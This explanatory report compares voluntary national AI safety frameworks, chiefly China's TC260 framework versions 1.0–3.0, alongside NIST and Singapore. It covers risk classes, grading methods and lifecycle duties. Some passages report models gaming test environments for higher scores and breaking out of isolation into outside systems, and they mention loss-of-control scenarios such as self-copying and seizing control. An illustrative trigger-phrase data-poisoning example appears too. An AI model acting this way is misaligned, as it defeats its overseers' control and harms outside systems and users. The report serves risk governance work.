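# Voluntary National AI Safety Frameworks: Risk Classification, Lifecycle Duties and the Path to Binding Law

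## What voluntary national AI safety frameworks are

A voluntary national AI safety framework is a document in which a government body describes the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends steps for companies and others to address them, without making those steps legally binding. The United States, China, Singapore, Japan, Australia and Canada have all issued at least one. They differ in length and ambition, but most set out tasks for the organisations that build, sell or use AI systems.

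China has the most elaborate of these frameworks and rewrites it every year. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes AI security standards, issued version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and the current version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI.

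### The basic terms

Voluntary national AI safety frameworks are what lawyers call soft law, meaning official guidance that states expectations but carries no legal penalty of its own. For example, an American company does not break federal law merely by ignoring the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF).

Risk classification means sorting risks by kind. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a language model that invents facts is a risk from the technology itself, while a criminal hijacking a company's automated assistant is a risk that arises from use. Risk grading means ranking a risk or an application by how serious it is. A chatbot recommending films would rank below the same chatbot advising on drug doses, because an invented fact might waste a film-goer's evening but could seriously harm a patient.

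A lifecycle duty is a task the drafters ask a named party to do at a given stage: research and development, deployment, operation or use. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, highlights examples from version 2.0, including providing a way to roll a model back to an earlier version at the development stage and keeping logs at the operation stage. The word "duty" overstates the force of these requests, since nobody can enforce them as they stand.

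Three roles recur throughout. The developer builds the model, such as a language model. The provider offers a service that runs on it, such as a tutoring app, and the user uses that service, as a school does when it adopts the app. One company can hold several roles, as Alibaba does by training models and selling services that run on them. TC260 lists all three parties in the principles of version 3.0 and calls for clear safety responsibilities for each. Version 1.0 already addressed all three, as the lawyer Liza Mark noted in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024).

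### The ladder of legal force in China

Chinese authorities regulate technology through several kinds of document, and they differ greatly in what happens to a company that disregards them. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

1. Technical document. A standards committee such as TC260 publishes analysis or advice, and no one has to follow it.
2. Practice guideline. TC260 gives working instructions for a narrow task, as it did in August 2023 for the labelling of AI-generated content. These have no legal force either.
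3. Recommended national standard, with the prefix GB/T. The national standards authorities issue it after formal drafting and public comment. China's Standardization Law encourages companies to adopt such standards and does not oblige them to, although a contract or a regulator's licensing practice can make one hard to avoid.
4. Mandatory national standard, with the prefix GB. Companies must comply, and may not sell products or services that fall short. The labelling of AI-generated content has had a standard of this rank since September 2025.
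5. Departmental rule. A ministry or a regulator such as the CAC issues it, and can punish breaches. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services are one.
6. Law. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes it, as with the Cybersecurity Law. Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank between departmental rules and laws.

The order of the two lowest levels is partly a convention, since neither is binding, though a practice guideline is closer to a set of instructions. Standards are not legislation in the strict sense, and a GB standard is binding only because a law makes it so.

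The Chinese Framework has the least legal force. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260 in its announcement, which Geopolitechs translated. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also describe 2.0 as non-binding in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). Version 3.0 is non-binding too. State television introduced it as a guiding document, not a compulsory law, in an interview that 杭州网 reproduced in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

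Content first stated in soft law can later become binding through a standard, a statute, a licence condition or a court's test, a process called hardening. Chinese bodies have done much work on standards, which sit between soft law and binding law. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the party's cyberspace office were among the bodies that planned a whole system of AI standards in MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, according to Sheehan and Singer.

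### Who writes the Chinese Framework, and what is in it

The drafters changed between versions. TC260 led the work on 1.0 and gathered comments from Chinese AI specialists and companies. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, led 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of 2.0 included the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and develops AI models, and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and chips. TC260 organised the work again for 3.0. The official notice, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the participants, along with other specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. Firms therefore help to write advice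 that regulators may later hold them to. Their involvement makes impractical demands less likely, and probably also demands that are inconvenient for them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* seems to be written mainly for a Chinese audience, although it is also meant for an international one. The introduction to Version 1.0 (2024) presents it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping's diplomatic proposal of October 2023, and to build consensus among governments, companies and international organisations. Every version has come with an official English translation. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless conclude that Version 2.0 is aimed mainly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They point to the standards that followed Version 1.0 and to the launch of Version 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, a week before the United Nations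 General Assembly. TC260 launched Version 3.0 at Cybersecurity Week too, so their reading still looks right.

Version 3.0 runs to 48 pages in Chinese, with the English text after them. It opens with five principles:

- tolerance of innovation within firm safety limits;
- agile governance that follows the risks;
- a combination of technical and managerial measures;
- international cooperation;
- trustworthy use that keeps AI under human control.

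The second part sorts risks into three classes: inherent risks from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. (The English contents page has both "secondary" and "derivative" for the last of these.)

A third part sets out technical countermeasures under the same three headings, so that a reader can go from a risk to its proposed remedy. For example, 2.0 warns that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through AI systems, and as one countermeasure it advises developers to keep sensitive material from those fields out of the training data.

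The fourth part covers governance, including national policy and institutions, the capacity to test and monitor systems, AI safety management, public and international consensus, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can try out new products with some room for error. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state media outlet 央广网, summarises the division of labour as government improving rules, standards and monitoring while companies build safety into every step from a product's design to its retirement. The fifth part gives guidelines for each stage, from developing models through deploying and operating applications to using them day to day.

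Three appendices follow, covering risk grading, AI agents and the principles of trustworthy AI. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems with limited human direction. The agent appendix fills nine pages, as many as the guidelines for all four stages combined, which suggests that agents worried the drafters in 2026.

According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, Version 2.0 added a separate class for derivative risks and a five-grade scale, and it organized its guidelines by lifecycle stage instead of by party. SESEC is a project that follows Chinese standards work for European standards bodies. Version 3.0 added the agent appendix and separate risk headings for agents and for embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot.

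SESEC counts two classes of risk in version 1.0, and Geopolitechs counts three. The counts probably differ because version 1.0 already mentioned effects on employment and the social order but didn't give them their own class.

### The frameworks of other countries

The best-known counterpart is the NIST AI RMF, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Singapore instead publishes a separate document for each new generation of technology, most recently the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from its telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

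| Country | Framework | Issuer | Edition and date | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST AI RMF | National Institute of Standards and Technology | 1.0, January 2023; supplement on generative AI, July 2024 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Frameworks | IMDA, with partner bodies | General, second edition, January 2020; generative AI, May 2024; agentic AI, version 1.5, 20 May 2026 (updated 5 June) | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
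| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications; Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | 1.0, April 2024; 1.1, March 2025 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption | National AI Centre | October 2025, following the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 | Organisations that adopt or develop AI |
| Canada | Voluntary Code of Conduct for advanced generative AI | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | September 2023 | Companies that develop or manage advanced generative systems |

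Japan's guidelines come closest to the Chinese Framework in the roles they define. Both have the same three, but the Japanese "user" is always a business, while TC260 also has advice for people who use AI applications. Canada's code is the only one of the five countries' texts that companies sign, and their signatures create a public record of who has promised what.

### Why governments keep them voluntary

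The reason Chinese officials and scholars give most readily for voluntary frameworks is speed. In an interview carried by 杭州网, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the release of three versions of China's framework in three years as governance by small, quick steps. TC260 wrote the idea into the principles of version 3.0, which call for a mechanism that runs alongside the technology and continually improves. Singapore has moved even faster, on a timetable few legislatures could keep. Its agent framework first appeared in January 2026 and had reached version 1.5 by May.

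Quick revision matters because the drafters do not know what they will have to regulate next. In the preface to 3.0, TC260 writes that AI models have begun to show signs of improving themselves, and leaves open whether the technology's pace and direction will outrun human foresight. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, argues that AI is harder to secure than ordinary IT systems because defences are still exploratory, testing is harder and established management methods fit badly. It concludes that industry needs a general framework to guide its actions. A binding rule written under these conditions could require the wrong test for years.

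Industrial policy also favors voluntary frameworks. TC260 states in version 3.0 of its framework that promoting AI innovation is the first priority, and makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. Sheehan and Singer judge that China in practice gives development more weight than risk, and that its policy community hopes technical standards and model evaluations will provide guardrails without burdensome new regulation. Other governments had other reasons. In a 2020 statute, the US Congress required NIST to develop a voluntary framework. Canada offered its code as a stopgap until a planned AI law was in place.

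The standard objection is that compliance is optional. A company can skip a recommendation it finds expensive, and the companies most inclined to do so may well be those whose products most need it. In the English excerpts printed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen responds that 3.0 serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, and that companies that adopt it will find it easier to win users' trust. This is a professor's expectation and does not commit the CAC to anything.

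Checking compliance with a framework also requires tests. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre, one of the drafting bodies, told state television in remarks reprinted by 央广网 that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. For those risks, even a company that wants to comply would struggle to prove that it has.

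The strength of the objection depends a good deal on which body backs the framework. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, so it cannot penalize a firm for ignoring its framework. The CAC guided the drafting of all three Chinese versions and also enforces China's binding rules on generative AI. A Chinese company that treats version 3.0 as mere advice runs the risk that its regulator will disagree.

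## How the frameworks sort AI risks into kinds

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework sorts AI risks into three classes, each based on a different view of AI. Inherent risks are the flaws and weak points that AI inevitably has as an information technology. Application risks arise because AI is also a tool that people can misuse or use to commit crimes. Derivative risks arise from AI as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence. They include its effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that it may escape human control. A risk's class does not indicate its severity, which TC260 grades separately.

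### Inherent risks

The inherent class has four headings: models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their operating environment.

Among model risks, TC260 lists unreliable safety mechanisms in both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the maker cannot fix every copy already in circulation. The criticism of open models also applies to China's own industry. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, partly because security teams can inspect and modify them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

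One of the algorithm risks is poor explainability. People cannot easily follow how deep learning systems reach their outputs. If such a system wrongly refused someone a loan, the bank might be unable to find the fault quickly or establish who was responsible for it.

The data heading has seven entries, the most of the four. The last covers synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If developers filter it badly and repeatedly mix it into the training set, the new model drifts from the real distribution of cases and stops representing rare ones. A diagnostic model trained this way might do well on influenza but miss an uncommon metabolic disease.

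Computing facilities include chips, the platforms that allocate work among them and the networks that link data centres. A flaw in any of these could let an attacker steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or hijack a training run. TC260 also places components in this category, such as development frameworks and the plug-ins that agents call.

### Application risks

The application class takes up about six of the eleven pages that TC260 devotes to classification, starting with agents, embodied AI and the impact on cybersecurity.

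For agents, one entry covers identity and permissions. An agent may open files or carry out sensitive operations without authorisation if a company gives it more access than its task needs or an attacker steals its credentials. For embodied AI, TC260 describes how a model's hallucination, a sensor's misreading or a hardware fault can injure someone in a factory, in an operating theatre or on the road.

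Under cybersecurity, TC260 warns that attackers no longer need much skill, because they can request a complex attack in ordinary language. A separate entry covers security products, many of which recognise attacks by fixed rules or samples of earlier attacks and may fail against software that changes its tactics during an attack. TC260 adds that AI capability is unevenly spread, so the balance between attackers and defenders may shift further in some places than in others.

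### Derivative risks

Derivative risks spread beyond the people who build or use a particular system. Employment is the usual example of a social derivative risk. If thousands of firms each automate a few jobs, the labour market changes even though no single product is at fault. The law professor Wen Yuheng gave the example of employment on state television when he explained what version 2.0 had added, and China Daily excerpted his remarks.

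The ethical concerns go back to version 1.0, in which TC260 warned that AI could sort people into groups and treat them unequally, and could widen the gap between regions with and without the technology. The same version included an entry on loss of control, which described AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The self-improving models in the preface to version 3.0 are closer to current engineering.

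### How the classes changed

Version 1.0 had only two classes of risk, inherent and application. TC260 divided the inherent class into risks from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. It divided the application class by where the harm would occur, whether in cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, or ethics. Loss of control was the last entry under ethics and in the whole list. The framework covered social effects from the start, and DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) described Version 1.0 as addressing the ethical and social implications of AI.

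Version 2.0 moved such effects into a separate derivative class. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the drafters explained in the preface that AI breakthroughs had exceeded expectations, and that they cited high-performance reasoning models. Jiang saw a larger change of method in that version, from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole lifecycle, though version 2.0 also kept the list and expanded it.

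TC260 kept the top classes in version 3.0 but rearranged the categories beneath them. Models and algorithms now have separate headings. Computing facilities and the operating environment cover much of what TC260 called AI systems in version 1.0. Most visibly, agents and embodied AI come first among the application risks, each under its own heading.

Wen explains that AI agents have reversed the direction of influence between the physical and virtual worlds. In the internet era, people carried their behaviour from the physical world into virtual space, whereas an agent's actions begin in virtual space and extend into the physical world. He calls this a structural change for governance. 杭州网 gives his explanation more fully than the English excerpts do.

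His argument explains the attention to agents better than the separate heading for them. A heading named after a technology is convenient while the technology is new, since a company that builds agents can turn straight to it. But the heading may become less useful if most AI products come to include an agent, as TC260 says personal assistants and phones already do, because nearly every application risk will then also be an agent risk.

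### From a risk to its remedy

The classification is meant to be used with the technical countermeasures in the document's third part, which follow the same order. The countermeasures get about half as much space as the risks. Those for derivative risks fill roughly one page, probably because few technical remedies exist. A developer can filter its training data, but changing a model's settings will not restore a translator's lost job, so governments have to rely on the broader policy measures in the fourth part for such problems.

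Data poisoning shows how a pair works. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on text from the public web, where an attacker has planted pages in which a certain phrase is always followed by a false refund policy. The model learns the association. It behaves normally until a customer uses the phrase, and then it promises a refund the company does not owe.

In version 1.0, TC260 listed as a data risk that attackers could tamper with training data or inject errors into it, making the model less accurate and reliable. As a countermeasure, it told developers to use truthful, precise, objective and diverse data from legitimate sources, and to filter out wrong or biased data promptly. Its guidelines for developers then included the task of improving how training data is sampled and tested for content and quality. A developer could therefore trace a named attack to a task for its data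 team.

TC260 has since widened its definition of this risk in version 3.0 to cover both contaminated training data and later tampering with material that the finished system consults, such as a knowledge base, document store, web page or agent's memory. This later tampering leaves the model's weights unchanged. Filtering training data does not protect against someone who edits a company's refund manual two months after release. The company that runs the service has to control who may change the manual and keep a record of changes so that it can undo them.

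The pairing is weakest at the last step, checking that the remedy works. One of the officials involved has acknowledged that China lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data. In the same 央广网 report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an assessment system in which companies evaluate themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. These reviews can do little about data poisoning until reviewers have a test for it.

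### The NIST lists

NIST starts from the qualities that a good system should have. The NIST AI RMF lists seven that make a system trustworthy:

- it does its intended job accurately and consistently;
- it does not endanger people, property or the environment;
- it withstands attacks and recovers from failures;
- someone answers for its results, and information about it is available;
- people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean;
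- it protects people's privacy;
- it treats people fairly, and its makers keep harmful bias in check.

Under NIST's framework, an organisation assesses how far its system has each quality in the setting where it will be used, and where the qualities conflict. For instance, a hospital might find that a more accurate diagnostic model is harder to explain to patients, and NIST leaves the hospital to decide how to balance the two.

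The supplement on generative AI, NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), does list risks. There are twelve, which the technology either creates or makes worse:

- access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- harm to data privacy;
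- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias and homogenisation, the tendency of outputs to become alike;
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much;
- damage to information integrity, such as disinformation at scale;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, meaning trouble that arrives with third-party parts.

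Neither list sorts risks by type of product, so data poisoning falls under information security whether the target is a chatbot or a warehouse robot. The profile arranges roughly two hundred suggested actions under the four functions of the NIST AI RMF and tags each with the one or more risks it addresses. For example, red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is listed as a way to test for data poisoning and several other attacks.

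TC260's design makes it easier to look things up. An engineer with a known problem can go to its heading and then to the countermeasures, and a standards committee can work through the entries to find which still lack a standard. But the design also requires upkeep, because TC260 has rearranged the headings twice in two years. A company that had matched its internal controls to version 2.0's numbering would have to redo part of that work.

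The American lists are more durable because the same trustworthiness characteristics apply to new kinds of machine, but readers have to do more work to apply them. A small company with no safety staff learns from the NIST AI RMF that its product should be secure and resilient, but must work out for itself which attacks to worry about. Two companies with the same product could both follow the advice and end up with different lists of risks. That freedom suits a body with no enforcement powers, but it would make it harder for a regulator to compare the companies.

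### One event, several classes

TC260's examples show how easily an incident can fall under more than one heading. TC260 places a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour under the model heading, among the inherent risks. There it cites reports of models that exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside. A second box, in the cybersecurity part of the application class, describes research and tests in which advanced models got past the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks.

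The two accounts may refer to some of the same incidents. If the model was working as an agent with excessive permissions, the incident also falls under the agent heading. If engineers could no longer stop the model, the incident would also be a small case of the loss of control that TC260 treats as a derivative risk.

Memory poisoning, or tampering with an agent's stored memory, has the same problem on a smaller scale because it appears in both the data entry on poisoning and the agent entry on memory.

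Such overlaps are hard to avoid because the headings use different criteria. The inherent class groups risks by the defective part, such as the data or the chips. The headings for agents and embodied AI group them by type of product, the cybersecurity heading by what is attacked, and the derivative class by how far the effects spread. A single incident can be described in all four ways, so it can fall under each heading.

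This overlap does little harm to a company looking for precautions. It may even help, because a developer who reads about models and a provider who reads about agents will each come across the danger. It is a bigger problem for an agency compiling national statistics on AI incidents, which would need a rule for choosing the main class to avoid recording one break-out three times.

NIST's generative AI profile has the same difficulty. It suggests an optional grouping of its twelve risks into technical faults, misuse by people and effects on society, which is close to TC260's three classes, but it puts data privacy in all three groups. The framework for agents from Singapore's regulator, IMDA, instead covers sources of risk, types of risk and systemic risks under separate headings, so a reader can record a faulty tool as the source and a data breach as the result.

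Some Chinese researchers want a similar separation. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing schemes for classifying and grading language model risks are fragmented and disconnected. They trace risk to the model's internal complexity combined with its interactions with the outside world, and treat inherent safety and application safety as two dimensions of analysis. This lets an analyst record both a weakness and how someone exploited it. They also propose a standard "risk label card" that AI and human experts would fill in together to describe real cases. The scheme covers only language models and has no dimension for slow social effects such as unemployment.

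### The breadth of the list

TC260's list also mixes subjects that many readers would expect to find in separate documents, including political content. The entry on injection attacks, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a model's input, and an entry on training data both give the output of illegal information as the harm. That category is broad in China, where the binding 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that promotes terrorism, incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A guardrail built to satisfy TC260 would therefore be expected to block calls for multi-party elections as well as bomb recipes.

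TC260 also lists supply chain risks. Under computing facilities, it writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain, which threatens access to chips, software, tools and services. A sudden loss of chips can disrupt an AI service, but the cause is another government's trade policy, and American officials defend the same export controls as a security measure. A Chinese developer can find a second supplier but otherwise has no influence over the risk.

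TC260 also includes threats to human survival among the dangers that call for timely action, and it proposes work on shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks.

Such breadth is useful partly because it shows more accurately than a list confined to technical safety what worries the people who will write the rules. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found content control in version 2.0 alongside open-source models, the labour market and loss of control. They value the document as evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks and as a possible preview of standards.

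Recent events also strengthen the case for including the catastrophic entries. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026), a columnist who has tried to resist apocalyptic talk about AI, takes seriously the warning in 3.0 that AI development may be accelerating itself. She cites incidents in which agents escaped test environments and breached other systems, and wants companies and researchers in China and the United States to have direct channels for sharing safety information. The Straits Times likewise reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic warn about.

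A broad list of risks need not overload companies if they deal only with the risks they actually run. In excerpts printed by China Daily, Wen said the level of safety measures should match the level of the specific risks found during innovation. On that view, a company that makes a film recommender can skip most of the list.

The main drawback of listing political concerns alongside technical risks is that it works against TC260's stated aim of a global framework with broad consensus. Foreign engineers could accept nearly everything TC260 writes about data poisoning, but their governments can hardly endorse a text that describes their export controls as malicious, and most democracies would refuse to treat political dissent as a safety defect. Foreign officials who want to cooperate on loss of control would do better to discuss the entries on that risk separately than to negotiate over the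 whole classification.

The American lists have also drawn political objections. NIST presented them as technical guidance, but a new administration saw political choices in them. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST AI RMF. Those subjects are close to three of the twelve risks in the generative AI profile: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

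## How a risk is graded by use, capability and scale

After a company identifies the kinds of risk its product carries, it must decide how much effort to put into each. In the principles of version 3.0, TC260 proposes grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, and matching countermeasures to the grade. A company that misgrades its product will either protect it too lightly or pay for safeguards it does not need.

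### Three dimensions and five levels

The application scenario is the setting in which people use a system and what they use it for. It is why a chatbot ranks as a lower risk when it recommends films than when it advises on drug doses.

The level of intelligence covers what a system can do and how far it can act without help. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, as models improve at long-range planning and calling tools. On that view, a program that drafts a reply for a clerk to check should rank below one that reads the inbox and sends replies without review.

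Scale is how widely people use the system. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a clinic with 100 conversations a day will get one roughly every three months, while a national service with ten million conversations a day will get a thousand daily.

Intelligence is probably the hardest of the three to score, because it can both lower and raise risk, and a single score doesn't separate the two effects. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, which is a reason for a hospital to prefer it. But it can also do more damage when it does go wrong, since it has more tools and is better at getting round restrictions.

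The list of dimensions is open-ended. The Chinese text of the principle ends the list with 等, roughly "and so on", so a regulator could add another dimension, such as whether the harm is reversible.

TC260 introduced five risk levels in version 2.0, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In version 1.0, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and scenarios. It also wanted developers to file a record with the authorities for systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or in specific industries. But version 1.0 set no levels, which DLA Piper contrasted with the four in the European Union's AI Act, each with its own requirements.

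In version 3.0, TC260 kept the three dimensions and put the grading principles in the first appendix, which is three pages long in Chinese. The state media outlet 央广网 reported that the new text puts more emphasis than earlier versions on grading, matching measures to the level of risk, and being practical to carry out.

A company needs thresholds, such as a number of users or a size of loss, to tell a "considerable" risk from a "major" one, and the names of the levels don't provide them. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in version 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". That description is fair, since other bodies still have to work out the details of the scale.

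### How the choice of rule changes the grade

The grading principle in the main text of version 3.0 lists the dimensions but not a method for combining them. The choice of method matters a good deal, as the invented example below shows. The scores are the author's own, and TC260 has not graded any of these products.

Suppose a hospital chain uses an assistant that asks arriving patients about their symptoms and suggests how urgently each needs a doctor. The assistant scores 4 for scenario because a mistake could delay urgent care, 2 for intelligence because it only asks questions and makes suggestions, and 5 for scale because hospitals across the country use it. Taking the highest score gives a grade of 5, or extremely serious. Averaging the three scores gives 3.7, which rounds to 4, or major.

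Now suppose another company sells the same model as a homework helper with just as many users. Only the scenario score changes, from 4 to 2. The average falls to 3.0, which is graded considerable, but the highest score is still 5.

| Product | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Highest score | Average | Scenario first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage assistant | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 5 |
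| Homework helper | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Popular film recommender | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Controller for the gates of one dam | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 |

The maximum rule puts all four products in the top level, including the film recommender, so it doesn't help a regulator decide which to inspect first. The average separates them but ranks the dam controller below the homework helper, because the controller's small scale offsets the chance of a flood.

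The last column uses a third rule, which starts from the scenario score and adds one level, up to a limit of 5, if either of the other scores is 4 or more. This ranks these four products more sensibly, but it depends heavily on getting the scenario right.

Some designers combine the two simpler rules. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that companies build for their own use, scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. It averages the scores that apply and also records the highest one, which counts towards the final tier. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 averages less than 1.2, so without the recorded maximum, the one serious problem would have little effect on its tier.

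### The draft national standard

TC260 is writing a national standard that would give companies a fuller method. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft one, Sheehan and Singer report. In April 2026 the committee listed the classification and grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI. In *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Mok (2026) dates the draft for comment to 15 July 2026, two months before version 3.0.

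The draft's dimensions differ a little from the framework's. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains that developers and operators would classify an application by three attributes:

- its scenario, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services;
- its task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously;
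- its intelligence capabilities.

Separating the task from the scenario is an improvement because the same hospital could use AI for triage in different ways. An assistant that suggests a priority to a nurse supports a decision, while one that reorders the queue by itself comes closer to autonomous control. Scale is not one of the three attributes used to classify an application, but the company could still consider it when assigning a grade.

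The standard is still a draft, so it binds nobody. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* lists it as in consultation, with a closing date of 13 September 2027. The year is probably a mistake for 2026, because Chinese national standards usually get about two months of public comment and 13 September is sixty days after 15 July.

The drafters of version 2.0 called on sector regulators to adopt the grading system and adapt it to their own fields, as Sheehan and Singer note. A health regulator, for instance, might measure scale in patients instead of user accounts and give triage a higher scenario score than appointment booking.

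TC260 has begun to involve sector bodies in related work. In January 2026 its secretariat circulated a draft general guide on the safe use of AI applications. The drafters included information centres of the health and education ministries, a transport information centre and two of the largest state banks. Drafts for healthcare and education followed in June, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The healthcare draft states that physicians remain the decision-makers in medical practice. A hospital that followed it could let the triage assistant advise but not decide, which would keep the assistant in a less risky type of task.

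Provinces are also adapting safety advice to local industry. Jiangsu, a manufacturing centre on the east coast, wrote a guide for its factories that accounts for each company's size and how much it uses AI, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026).

Grades may stop being comparable when each sector adapts them. If the banking regulator calls a loss of 10 million yuan "major" and the health regulator reserves the word for deaths, a company that serves both sectors learns little from having the same grade in each. Taiwan has tried to limit this problem by fixing the procedure. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) sets out steps for identifying, assessing and responding to AI risks, and sector authorities have to follow them when they write their own rules under Taiwan's AI Basic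 Act. TC260 can only ask Chinese regulators to follow a common procedure. The Taiwanese authorities' rules can still differ, but an outsider can at least see how each authority arrived at them.

### Grading by likelihood and severity

Most risk managers outside China start from two other quantities, the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The NIST AI RMF defines risk as a composite measure of both. The simplest version multiplies the two, so a fault with a 1% chance each year of exposing 100,000 medical records counts as an expected loss of 1,000 records a year.

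NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, or how much risk it is ready to accept, subject to any laws that apply. Two hospitals could agree on the figure of 1,000 records, yet one might buy the system and the other refuse it. Where catastrophic risks are present, however, NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks.

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes NIST's idea of risk as contextual, measured and iterative, and the EU's as a largely static list in which a system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose. TC260's method falls somewhere between them. It fixes its dimensions in advance, but a product's grade should change as its scale and intelligence change.

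TC260's dimensions are features that someone can observe before anything has gone wrong, and they do not include likelihood. This is an advantage for a new product with no accident record, but it gives a company little credit for good engineering. Two triage assistants with the same users and abilities would receive the same grade even if one made a tenth as many mistakes as the other.

For language models, Jia and colleagues use a finer method adapted from DREAD, a software security scoring system. The original DREAD rates a weakness by the damage it could do, how easily attackers can reproduce, exploit and discover it, and how many users it affects. The result is a map of high, medium and low risks. The method suits deliberate attacks better than accidents because three of the five original criteria concern an attacker.

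CAICT, the state research institute, ranked governance priorities by technological maturity as well as severity of harm and likelihood in a November 2025 report, which AI Safety in China summarised. Risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems come first, though CAICT gave no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because they are common and the technology is mature but the harm is relatively low. Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage are among the low priorities.

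CAICT graded loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) as a medium to low risk. It rated the severity very high, but the near-term likelihood and the technology's maturity low. It advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The third variable arguably counts the same thing twice. Immature technology is one of the main reasons a harm is unlikely to happen soon, so a risk from future systems scores lower on both maturity and likelihood. A defender of CAICT could answer that it was ranking where to spend effort first, not how bad the harm would be. That is reasonable for an annual budget, but less so for safeguards that take many years to develop, because work on them has to start while the risk still ranks low.

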